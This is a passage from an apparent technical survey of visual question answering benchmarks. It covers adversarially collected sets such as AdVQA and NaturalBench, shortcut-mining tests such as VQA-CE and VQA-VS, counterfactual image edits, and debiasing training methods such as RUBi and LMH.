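I doubt that choosing a saved version of the model accounts for the 16-point gap. Fine-tuning VisualBERT and ViLBERT on the same validation questions, which uses far more of their information, raised scores by only 6 to 8 points. It is more plausible that the workers fitted their questions to one copy of the model. But a large gap would appear even if they had learned nothing about how that copy behaves, because the selection removed the questions it answered correctly.

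One check would be to score the retrained version on the VQA v2 questions that the attacked copy misses. If it also scored about 30% there, the gap could be explained without the workers' behaviour. By the formula, this would happen if both models were right on about 62% of VQA v2 questions, compared with 51% if their errors were independent. That much overlap seems quite possible for two versions of one architecture trained on the same data, but Sheng and colleagues do not report it.

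The retrained version scores about the same as the other models that use both an image and a question, so sharing an architecture with the attacked copy did not obviously lower its score. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the questions mostly expose weaknesses of VQA methods in general. Their results fit this conclusion, but the models also shared most of their VQA training data, which could also cause shared errors.

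The attacked copy scores 13.89%, instead of the zero expected from the formula, almost entirely because some of the ten later annotators also gave its rejected answers. A match with one annotator earns 30% credit on a question, so single matches on 46% of the questions would be enough to produce this score. Any model that repeated all of the copy's answers would get the same score, so part of the other models' scores may be credit for the same rejected answers.

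### Whether the ranking is fair

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a model can lead an adversarial benchmark by making different errors from the attacked model rather than fewer. The formula shows how. In this invented example, *f* scores 70% on the whole pool:

| Model | Accuracy on the pool | Right together with *f* | Score where *f* is wrong |
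|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 68% | 23% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 50% |

Model B is worse than A and *f*, but it scores much higher than either on the adversarial set. B also fails on 20% of the pool where *f* succeeds, but the set contains none of those questions. Bowman and Dahl worry that such sets reward researchers for making models different from the attacked model without making them better, for example by avoiding its pretraining data.

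AdVQA contains a reversal of this kind. MMBT scores 49.27% on VQA v2 and the large version of UNITER scores 73.58%, but MMBT scores higher on AdVQA, with 30.80% to UNITER's 29.66%. This may only be because MMBT's errors overlap less with MoViE+MCAN's, and it would be odd to conclude that MMBT is the better model.

Selection also removes questions that test skills the attacked model has mastered, though Bowman and Dahl point out that the task may still require those skills. If MoViE+MCAN almost never confused cats with dogs, a later model that often confused them would lose very little accuracy on AdVQA. This is one reason such a set becomes less informative as models change. AdVQA targets the weaknesses of a 2020 model and can miss weaknesses that appear only in later ones.

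In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of attacked model matters. They filtered four existing text datasets against each of 18 language models, using a program instead of human writers. The program trained many simple classifiers on the attacked model's internal representations, discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this on the remaining questions.

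Filtering against stronger models generally made the sets harder for all models. On one dataset with three possible answers, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model was attacked. A tested model built from the same pretrained model as the attacked one nearly always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some instability is expected when all the scores fall in a narrow range near chance.

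Human-written adversarial sets gave weaker evidence of the same problem. In two rounds of Adversarial NLI, the attacked model scored well below chance while most others scored near chance, but Phang and colleagues had too few such datasets for a firm conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the attacked one to judge how hard a set is. Following this advice on AdVQA means disregarding the attacked model's 13.89% accuracy when judging the set's difficulty.

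They also found that filtering favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most contentious answers. That finding probably does not apply to AdVQA, whose annotators agreed more often than VQA v2's, presumably because other workers had checked each question before it was added.

### Repeating the collection against new models

The main reply to these criticisms is that an adversarial set need not stay fixed. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe an online platform where people attack current models in successive rounds. Sheng and colleagues used it to collect AdVQA and suggest continuing with questions written against newer models.

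Kiela and colleagues accept several of the objections. They agree that writers may concentrate on one weakness while models forget what earlier rounds tested, so they recommend scoring models on every past round as well as on good fixed test sets. They also suggest attacking a group of models with different architectures and several seeds, so that the questions don't depend too much on one model. AdVQA's seed result supports this suggestion. They admit that the group can't include models that don't exist yet, and they can only assume that a group of good current models is a reasonable substitute.

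Dynabench also measures the share of all attempted questions that fool the model, counting only errors that other people have confirmed. This rate does not suffer from the selection problem in the same way, because it includes the model's successes as well as its failures. Bowman and Dahl are open to a similar idea, a periodic competition that compares how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Each system would face its own attackers, so none would gain merely because its errors differ from a rival's. The results would still depend on the question writers' skill and effort, and conditions would need to be similar for each system.

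Cost is a practical obstacle to collecting adversarial examples. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary datasets for the same task. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) noted that ordinary collection is probably cheaper because adversarial examples need checking. The cost is likely to rise as models improve and writers need more attempts to fool the model, although a harder benchmark may also stay useful for longer.

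It is less clear whether repeated rounds produce better models. In Dynabench's hate speech project, the error rate fell over four rounds of attack and retraining, and the final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. Over AVQA's three rounds, however, training on earlier attacks barely improved accuracy on later ones.

Kaushik and colleagues found a similar limit for text. On three older adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 other, varied datasets, models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse. Training on adversarial data seems to help mainly with other adversarial data, so Kiela and colleagues advise mixing it with ordinary examples. Sheng and colleagues ask researchers to keep reporting VQA v2 scores alongside AdVQA scores because they do not want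 models to improve on one by getting worse on the other.

### NaturalBench: filtering against image–caption models

*NaturalBench* (2024) searches captioned photographs for difficult pairs using CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a caption fits an image, instead of attacking a VQA model. It selects pairs for which these models score the wrong combination of image and caption higher than the correct one. The photographs in these pairs tend to be similar. For one source of photographs, the search produced about 2,000 pairs, of which 1,200 remained after people removed those where one caption could describe both images.

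ChatGPT then received the two captions and wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs. Two people answered each question from the photographs, and the researchers kept the question only if the two people agreed. The English part has 7,600 image-question pairs, and another 2,400 pairs are in Chinese or Hindi.

Each test item has two photographs and two questions, and the answer to each question changes with the photograph. This extends the paired images of VQA v2 and adds group accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers all four combinations correctly. A model that ignores the photographs gives each question the same answer for both and scores zero, while random guessing scores 6.3%.

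| Model | Single answers | Both photographs for a question | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 79.9% | 61.3% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |

The newest of these models date from 2025, so the table is not a guide to the best systems now.

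Much of the gap between o3 and people comes from the scoring rule, which counts a group as correct only if all four answers are right. The gap is 37 points for groups but 11 for single answers. With 86.1% accuracy on single answers, o3 would get all four right 55% of the time if its answers were independent, and this matches its group score. LLaVA-1.5 scores 14.8% on groups, below the 22.5% that the same calculation predicts, probably because it often gives the same answer for both photographs and so gets one of them wrong.

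Many models are biased towards answering "yes", or "B" on multiple-choice questions. To measure the effect of this bias, the researchers adjusted the threshold for choosing an answer separately for each group, so that each answer appeared twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment relies on knowing that the answers must differ, which nobody knows when asking a single question. But the increase suggests that GPT-4o often has useful information about which photograph fits an answer better and does not use it well enough to overcome its bias.

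Because no VQA model took part in the filtering, NaturalBench should be less biased against any one of them than AdVQA is. It is still not completely neutral, because LLaVA-1.5 and several others process images with a version of CLIP and may share some of the errors that determined which photographs entered the set. Their scores are not obviously lower as a result, but the models differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

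### Programs that search for failures

In more recent work, a model takes over the role of the human attacker. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one model to write questions about 1,000 COCO photographs that another model, which stays fixed, will answer wrongly. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. A third model checks each question and answer. The reward is

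reward = *a* × (novelty in meaning + novelty in opening words) × valid × wrong − *b* × (1 − valid).

"Valid" is 1 if the question is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has an unambiguous answer, and 0 otherwise. "Wrong" is 1 if the target model's answer is incorrect, and *a* and *b* are constants. The question writer is therefore penalized for an invalid question and rewarded for a valid one only if it causes an error. The novelty terms reduce the reward for questions that resemble earlier successes, which partly addresses Bowman and Dahl's concern that attacks will concentrate on a few weaknesses.

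In one test, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL served as both the question writer and the target. Before the writer was fine-tuned, the target answered 32.2% of its valid questions incorrectly. Ordinary fine-tuning on existing collections of difficult questions raised this to 37.0% but lowered a measure of the questions' variety from 56.3 to 43.8. Jain and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning method instead produces questions that ask about finer details and combine more skills as training continues.

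Automatic marking is a weakness of this approach. Jain and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the final evaluation. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 80% of judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of judgements about whether the target model had failed. With that much disagreement, the rates are more useful for finding likely weaknesses than for ranking models with close scores. AdVQA's slower procedure, in which people confirm each error, is safer for a benchmark.

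*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) uses a similar loop to develop a small model meant to run on a user's own device. A larger "teacher" model generates questions for it, sorts its failures under 19 labels and uses the resulting catalogue to plan the next round. The teacher is designed to return to known weak spots, which is useful for deciding what to fix. But if the teacher got better at choosing questions that the small model fails, the failure rate could rise from one round to the next even if the small model had not changed.

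## Counterexamples to shortcuts that combine words and objects: VQA-CE

The questions in AdVQA depend on which model the workers attacked. Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE without using any VQA model, because they took their rules about words and objects from VQA v2's training data. Researchers who have already trained a model on that data can score it on VQA-CE without retraining it.

### From training examples to rules

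The process starts with Faster R-CNN, a program that finds and labels objects in a photograph. Dancette and colleagues turned each of about 413,000 training examples into a list of yes-or-no entries. About 13,000 entries record whether a word occurs in the question, 1,600 record whether the program found a given kind of object, and 3,000 record the answer. The list leaves out the order of the words and the number and position of the objects, so "Is the dog on the bed?" and "Is the bed on the dog?" have identical word entries.

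A second program, GMiner, then searched for sets of entries that often occur together, such as the words "what", "color" and "plant" with the answer "green". The minimum was about 8 training examples. Every frequent set that contains an answer becomes a rule: if the other entries are present, predict that answer. Two numbers describe a rule:

support = number of examples that contain the rule's words and objects

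confidence = (number of those examples with the rule's answer) / support

The minimum of 8 applies to the whole set, including the answer, so a rule must be right at least 8 times in the training data. Its support can be much larger.

Dancette and colleagues removed rules with a confidence below 30%. When several rules had the same words and objects but different answers, they kept only the one with the highest confidence. They also removed a rule if a shorter version gave the same answer with higher confidence. For example, if "is" and "there" predict "yes" with 70% confidence, and adding "cat" lowers this to 60%, only the shorter rule stays.

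They chose the minimum support and confidence by trying several combinations and keeping the one that made the rules, as a group, most accurate on the validation set. The 30% limit is therefore a practical choice, not a boundary between shortcuts and legitimate knowledge.

### A rule that predicts "tennis"

The rule that predicts "tennis" from the words "what" and "sport" and a racket in the image has a support of 667 training examples and a confidence of 98.05%, so it is wrong on 13 of them. On the validation set, it is right on 288 of 291 examples (98.97%).

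One exception is the question about the soccer field in the background. The rule fails because the racket is in a different part of the photograph. UpDown, a VQA model that represents an image as a set of detected objects, also answers "tennis", and so does ViLBERT. A model that receives only the question answers "baseball".

It may seem odd to call such a reliable rule a shortcut. But its high confidence reflects the fact that people who photograph rackets and ask about sport usually mean tennis. The rule has no way to tell when they mean something else. Other rules have the same weakness:

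| Words in the question | Object in the photograph | Predicted answer | Right in training | Right in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what, sport | racket | tennis | 98.05% of 667 | 98.97% of 291 |
| what, color, is, snow | none needed | white | 90.62% of 95 | 95.65% of 92 |
| what, they, playing | controller | wii | 100% of 30 | 88.9% of 9 |
| what, is, carrying | kite | kite | 66.7% of 21 | 60.0% of 5 |

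The snow rule, for example, fails on a question about the colour of a snow suit, which is pink.

Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million rules, more than two for every training example. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and a million, or about 90%, are multimodal. The multimodal share is high partly because the method counts rules separately even if they differ only in the object added. A photograph usually contains many labelled objects, so one informative pair of words can produce dozens of these near-duplicates. The filters remove a near-duplicate only if the added object makes the rule less accurate.

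The most confident rule that matches an example is multimodal 91.80% of the time. This isn't conclusive either, because multimodal rules are the most numerous and so have the most chances to rank first.

### Dividing the validation set

Dancette and colleagues applied the rules to all 214,354 validation examples and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Condition | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
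| Counterexamples | At least one rule matches, and every matching rule is wrong | 63,298 | 29.5% |
| Easy | At least one matching rule is right | 147,681 | 68.9% |
| Unmatched | No rule matches | 3,375 | 1.6% |

The unmatched questions tend to be unusual, such as "What website copyrighted the picture?", and VQA-CE leaves them out.

VQA-CE counts an example as easy if at least one matching rule is correct, even if dozens of others are wrong. A model could therefore still get some easy questions wrong by following a shortcut. VQA-CE's counterexamples are the strictest cases, and the easy examples probably include many milder ones.

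Because the groups do not overlap, a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall = 0.295 × counterexamples + 0.689 × easy + 0.016 × unmatched.

UpDown's overall accuracy is 63.52%. It scores 33.91% on the counterexamples, which contribute 10.01 points to the overall accuracy, and 76.69% on the easy examples, which contribute 52.84 points. The unmatched examples contribute the remaining 0.67 points.

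The formula explains how a model can improve overall while getting worse on the counterexamples. BLOCK uses the same kind of object information as UpDown but combines it with the question in a more complex way. It scores 0.96 points higher on the easy examples and 1.00 point lower on the counterexamples:

0.689 × 0.96 − 0.295 × 1.00 ≈ 0.66 − 0.30 ≈ 0.37 points.

BLOCK therefore leads by 0.37 points on VQA v2's validation set. The set has 2.3 times as many easy examples as counterexamples, so a one-point gain on the easy examples can offset a loss of up to 2.3 points on the counterexamples.

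Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's method of combining image and question captures shortcuts better. That is possible, but they report only one score per model. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, retraining a single architecture with a new random seed changed its VQA v2 accuracy by almost four points, so a one-point difference between two models could be chance. BLOCK could also be better at yes/no questions, most of which are in the easy group. In either case, the arithmetic is sound and is a good reason to report the groups separately.

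### Scores of the rules and of models with half the input

Dancette and colleagues also turned the rules into a simple VQA model. For each training example, they kept the most confident rule that gave the right answer, which left 115,718 different rules. The model answers a new question by taking a vote among all the matching rules, weighted by their confidence. If no rule matches, it answers "yes".

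| Model | All validation examples | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Image only | 23.70% | 1.58% | 33.58% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |

The rules score zero on the counterexamples because this group contains only examples on which every matching rule is wrong. They score 61.13% on the easy examples. Each of these has at least one correct rule, but the vote often goes to a wrong answer.

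Although most of the rules use the image, together they are slightly less accurate than a neural network that sees only the question. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence that language priors have become a minor problem.

VQA-CE removes the shortcuts that the mining found, but the question-only network still gets 11.59% on the counterexamples. It can use word order, longer combinations of words and regularities too weak to pass the 30% limit.

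### When a model agrees with a rule

To find out which shortcuts a model may use, Dancette and colleagues compared its answers with those of each rule on the validation examples that the rule matches. The resulting score appears to be the share of examples on which the model and the rule give the same answer, though they call it a correlation coefficient. The table shows some of the rules for which UpDown and ViLBERT both always give the rule's answer. The number of wrong predictions can be calculated from each rule's confidence and support.

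| Rule | Matching examples | Rule is wrong on | UpDown and ViLBERT agree | Question-only model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doing", with a man, surfboard and hand → surfing | 55 | 7 | 100% | 23.6% |
| "sport", "this", "what", with a skateboard → skateboarding | 31 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| "picture", "where", with a beach and people → beach | 10 | 1 | 100% | 90.0% |
| "holding", "this", "what", with a racket → tennis racket | 3 | 2 | 100% | 33.3% |

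A rule's wrong predictions show best whether a model follows it, because any good model should agree with the rule when it is right. On all 7 surfing examples where the rule is wrong, both models make the same mistake as the rule, which is hard to attribute to luck. The question-only model seldom agrees with the surfing and skateboarding rules, so the image must contribute to the other models' answers.

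A model's agreement with a rule does not prove that the model uses it. Dancette and colleagues chose these rules from more than a million because the agreement was high, and many rules match only a few examples. A model with an independent 80% chance of giving a rule's answer each time would agree with the rule on five out of five examples about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Many rules also overlap. A model that answered "surfing" whenever it saw a surfboard and the word "doing" would agree perfectly with the longer rule without using the man or the hand. Object detector errors could also make a model agree with a rule. Dancette and colleagues show a counterexample in which the detector mistook a scooter for a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT also take their image information from an object detector, so a similar mistake could lead them to the rule's answer without any shortcut.

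A stronger test would be to change the cue and check whether the answer changes too. If removing the racket from a photograph changed the model's answer from "tennis" to "soccer", the racket would be a cause of the error.

### Whether the counterexamples are simply harder

UpDown scores almost 43 points lower on the counterexamples than on the easy examples, but some of that gap would exist even if it used no shortcuts. Most yes/no questions are in the easy group, whereas questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why" are mostly counterexamples. A question that starts with "what" can have hundreds of plausible answers, which makes it harder to answer than a yes/no question.

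Question type alone could produce a gap in accuracy between the easy examples and the counterexamples. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions and 50% of all others correctly, whether or not a shortcut works. About 38% of VQA v2's test questions are yes/no questions. If the validation set has the same share and all its yes/no questions are in the easy group, they make up about 56% of that group. The model then scores about 67% on the easy examples and 50% on the counterexamples, a gap of 17 points. The real gap is much larger, so question type probably explains only part of it. Comparing counterexamples with easy examples of the same type would give a better estimate of the shortcuts' effect.

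A wrong label also makes an example more likely to become a counterexample, because a rule that predicts the correct answer is counted as wrong. Dancette and colleagues inspected examples by hand and found that only a minority had wrong labels or ambiguous questions, but they give no percentage. They also don't report human accuracy on the counterexamples, which would show how high a model could reasonably score.

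To check the effect of detector errors, they repeated the whole process with COCO's human-made object labels. UpDown's accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 33.91% to 37.77%, and the question-only model's from 11.59% to 13.98%. BLOCK again did worse than UpDown on the counterexamples (37.06%) and better on the easy examples. The improvement may not be due to cleaner labels alone, because COCO's annotators labelled only 80 kinds of object. This left fewer specific rules to find, and about 15,100 examples matched no rule, up from 3,375.

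The pattern also appears on the original 2015 version of the dataset, which lacks VQA v2's paired photographs. UpDown scores 31.71% on that version's counterexamples and 78.49% on its easy examples.

### VQA-VS: a separate test for each kind of shortcut

VQA-CE gives a single score for all its rules. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS, which has a test set for each of nine kinds of shortcut. Four use only the question: its opening words, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or the opening words with a keyword. Two use only the image, either one object or a pair of objects. The other three combine an object with the opening words, with a keyword, or with both.

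Si and colleagues merged VQA v2's training and validation examples and divided them again at random, with 461,124 for training, 32,723 for validation and 164,264 for testing. A model must therefore train on the new division before it can take the test. They then chose each example's keyword by scoring how strongly every word *w* in the question is associated with the answer *a*:

association = log [ *f*(*w*, *a*) / (*f*(*w*) × *f*(*a*) / *K*) ].

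Here *f* is the number of examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and *K* is the number of examples in the dataset. The fraction compares how often the word and answer occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For "What color is the banana?", the keyword is "banana". Si and colleagues chose the key objects similarly.

Next, they grouped test questions with the same keyword, object or combination, and looked for groups in which some answers are much more common than others. Their measure is

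balance = −Σ *p* log *p* / log *M*,

where *p* is the share of each answer in the group and *M* is the number of different answers. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common and close to 0 if one dominates. They treated a group as unbalanced if it scored below 0.9.

Suppose a group has 100 questions with the keyword "banana", of which 80 have the answer "yellow", 15 "green" and 5 "brown". The balance is 0.56, so the group is unbalanced. Si and colleagues count an answer as rare if its count is below 1.2 times the average count per answer, which here is 1.2 × 33.3 = 40. The 20 questions answered "green" or "brown" therefore enter the keyword test set.

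| Test set | Questions | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 164,264 | 65.20% | 72.21% |
| Rare answers for the opening words | 23,816 | 32.43% | 36.46% |
| Rare answers for the object | 38,423 | 33.39% | 37.69% |
| Rare answers for the keyword | 27,730 | 45.10% | 51.95% |
| Rare answers for the opening words and object | 27,484 | 46.45% | 53.54% |
| Rare answers for the keyword and object | 17,447 | 54.29% | 62.46% |
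| Rare answers for the opening words, keyword and object | 9,249 | 56.92% | 67.44% |

Both models do worse on all nine sets than on ordinary questions, and Si and colleagues conclude that models learn all nine kinds of shortcut. Scores are lower for opening words and single objects than for multimodal shortcuts, but this does not show that those shortcuts do more harm, because some test sets are probably harder due to having answers that are rarer overall. An answer that is rare among all "what color" questions is rare almost everywhere, while "green" is rare only for bananas. The sets also overlap, and 79% of the questions in the set for opening words are also in the set for objects.

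Si and colleagues also trained UpDown on different mixtures of examples with common and rare answers, keeping the number of training examples the same. As the share with common answers rose, accuracy on the rare-answer test questions fell substantially. The test questions did not change, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall. Accuracy on questions with common answers levelled off once such examples made up about 30% of the training data, which suggests that models learn the regularities in these examples quickly.

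### Probing newer benchmarks without the image

Rule mining requires access to the training data and labels for the objects in each image. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that annotating the web-scale data used to train current vision-language models is impractical. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts in the test questions or in a model's behaviour.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divided a benchmark's test questions into five parts. They trained a text-only language model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested the model on every part. Comparing the model's scores before and after training separates what it already knew from what it learned from patterns in the benchmark.

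| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate questions from templates, which leaves patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are closer in 60 out of 64 cases. MMMU seems free of such patterns, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge.

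Benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions can have even simpler shortcuts, which need only the text or only the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained text-only and image-only probes on several of these benchmarks. In one part of MM-UPD, the text-only probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the benchmark's designers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting answer options. In a part of another benchmark, the image-only probe did equally well because masking had left visible traces in the images.

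*Chimera* (2025) tested 15 models on normal and blank images. Qwen models relied heavily on the wording of the questions and answer options, while larger models relied on it somewhat less.

None of these tests can find the tennis rule, because the rule depends on both the question and the image. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a probe without the image cannot detect patterns that involve the image.

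### Comparing images with and without a cue

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) came closer to VQA-CE by testing how models depend on objects that usually occur together. For each target object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs of the target by how confidently it found each cue. The researchers asked a vision-language model whether the target was present in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

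On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised the target 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. The cue also caused errors when the target was absent. In images with no fire hydrant, Llama 3.2 reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

Hosseini and colleagues kept the cue with the largest effect for each object, so these figures describe strong cues rather than typical ones. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as a hydrant in a warehouse that might be smaller or partly hidden. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline to rule out chance, but this does not control for such differences.

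Yang and colleagues collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then asked the model to propose which errors were due to a misleading cue. People reviewed the proposals and accepted 194. For each of these, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept 124 cases in which removing the cue raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. In about a third of these cases, the cue was an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles held by somebody who is walking.

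All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 original questions. GPT-4o had one of the two lowest scores, 15.32%, but the researchers had selected the questions from its errors, so its score has the same problem as the attacked model's score on AdVQA. The generated pictures are a fairer test for GPT-4o. On those with the cue, it scored 47.02% and o3 scored 50.00%, not far above the 40.70% expected from guessing. Both models scored above 80% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

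### Editing a familiar object

The cleanest tests change one detail of an image and keep the rest. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes or legs. All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual count.

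The average includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, as expected from guessing. Their average on the other six kinds of image was about 11%. Vo and colleagues report similar failures by GPT-5 and Grok-4. When the researchers removed the background, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14% and the share of stock answers fell by more than half. This is evidence that the background helps cause the errors. Agreement between a model's answers and a mined rule could not provide such evidence.

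Some of the images may be hard for anyone, since people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on an easier set they made of 554 image pairs, mostly with small counts. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of parts and the other shows a different number, for example a rabbit with four ears. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%.

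The models' errors appear to come from a shortcut rather than poor counting, since 39.1% of all answers on the altered pictures gave the usual number and only 11.4% gave another wrong number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures (96.9%), but on the altered ones it scored 47.5%, behind two smaller open models, Gemma 4 (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 (62.1%). As with UpDown and BLOCK, the ranking changed when the usual answer was wrong.

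The shortcut seems to start with recognising the animal or object in the picture. Replacing a name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal" made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognition causes at least some of the errors.

Such images give clearer evidence about causes than VQA-CE does, but they are less like normal use. Users rarely need a model to count the ears of a four-eared rabbit, but they might well ask about the field behind a tennis player. Two is also a sensible default answer for the number of ears on a rabbit, and the models' mistake is to give it even when the picture clearly shows four.

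Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised average accuracy by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for their main tests. Switching it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 3.8 points. The researchers did not repeat this check with the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which might benefit more from reasoning.

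## Training methods meant to reduce shortcuts

Warning a trained model about altered pictures did little to stop it from giving the usual answer. Other researchers have tried to prevent shortcuts during training. They developed most of their VQA methods on VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a re-split of VQA data that Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*.

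### How VQA-CP separates the answers

Agrawal and colleagues merged VQA v2's training and validation questions and grouped them by their first few words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". A program then assigned each group to either training or test, ensuring that nearly all the words in the test questions also occur in training. This produced about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

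Suppose 1,000 questions begin with "What color is the" and have four different answers (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | All questions | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 400 | 400 (62%) | 0 |
| red | 250 | 250 (38%) | 0 |
| black | 250 | 0 | 250 (71%) |
| brown | 100 | 0 | 100 (29%) |

A model that always answers "white" is right on 62% of the training questions and none of the test questions. With a random split, it would be right on about 40% of both. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model that relies on the image should still recognise black, even if "white" was the usual answer in training.

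The training and test answers are not cleanly separated, partly because annotators disagree. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that 80% of the training answers about the colour of bananas are "yellow", while most of the test answers are "green".

Every model Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on VQA-CP. A question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on VQA-CP. UpDown scores 39.74% on VQA-CP, almost 24 points below its VQA v2 score.

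### Training alongside a question-only model

Ordinary training computes a loss for each example and adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. An example the model already answers confidently and correctly has a small loss, so it changes the model little.

RUBi makes the loss smaller for examples that a model could answer from the question alone. During training, Cadene and colleagues add a question-only branch that produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. They multiply the VQA model's scores by these numbers before computing the loss:

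loss = −log softmax(*s* × *m*)[correct answer].

Here *s* stands for the VQA model's scores and *m* for the branch's numbers, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. A second loss trains the branch to predict the answer by itself.

In Cadene and colleagues' illustration, the VQA model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 for a yellow banana. The question-only branch also favours "yellow", which raises the combined probability to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, the branch still favours "yellow", so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Green bananas therefore influence the model more than they would in ordinary training. After training, the researchers remove the branch and use the VQA model alone.

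Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed a related method, LMH (short for Learned-Mixin +H). They first train a simple model that receives only the question type, such as "What color is the". They then train the VQA model on a combination of the two models' predictions:

combined probability ∝ *p* × *b*^*g*.

For each answer, *p* is the VQA model's probability and *b* is the simple model's. The exponent *g* varies by example and controls how much the simple model counts. Suppose the simple model gives "white" 0.8 and "black" 0.2, while the VQA model gives each 0.5. With *g* = 1, the combined probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.22 if the right answer is "white" and 1.61 if it is "black", compared with 0.69 in either case for the VQA model alone. Clark and colleagues' VQA version applies the same principle but treats every answer as a separate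 yes-or-no decision.

Because the VQA model learns *g* during training, it can set *g* to zero, which removes the simple model's effect, and learn the shortcut itself. The "H" in LMH refers to an extra loss term that discourages this by keeping the simple model's contribution far from uniform. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the method raised UpDown's VQA-CP score from 39.18% to 48.69% without this term and to 52.05% with it.

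Clark and colleagues also note that examples the simple model answers well contribute little to training, so the VQA model effectively has less data to learn from.

### Altered examples and random photographs

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, add altered copies of the training examples. Their method, CSS, hides either important objects in the photograph or important words in the question. For a photograph, it works as follows:

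1. Find the objects whose labels are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
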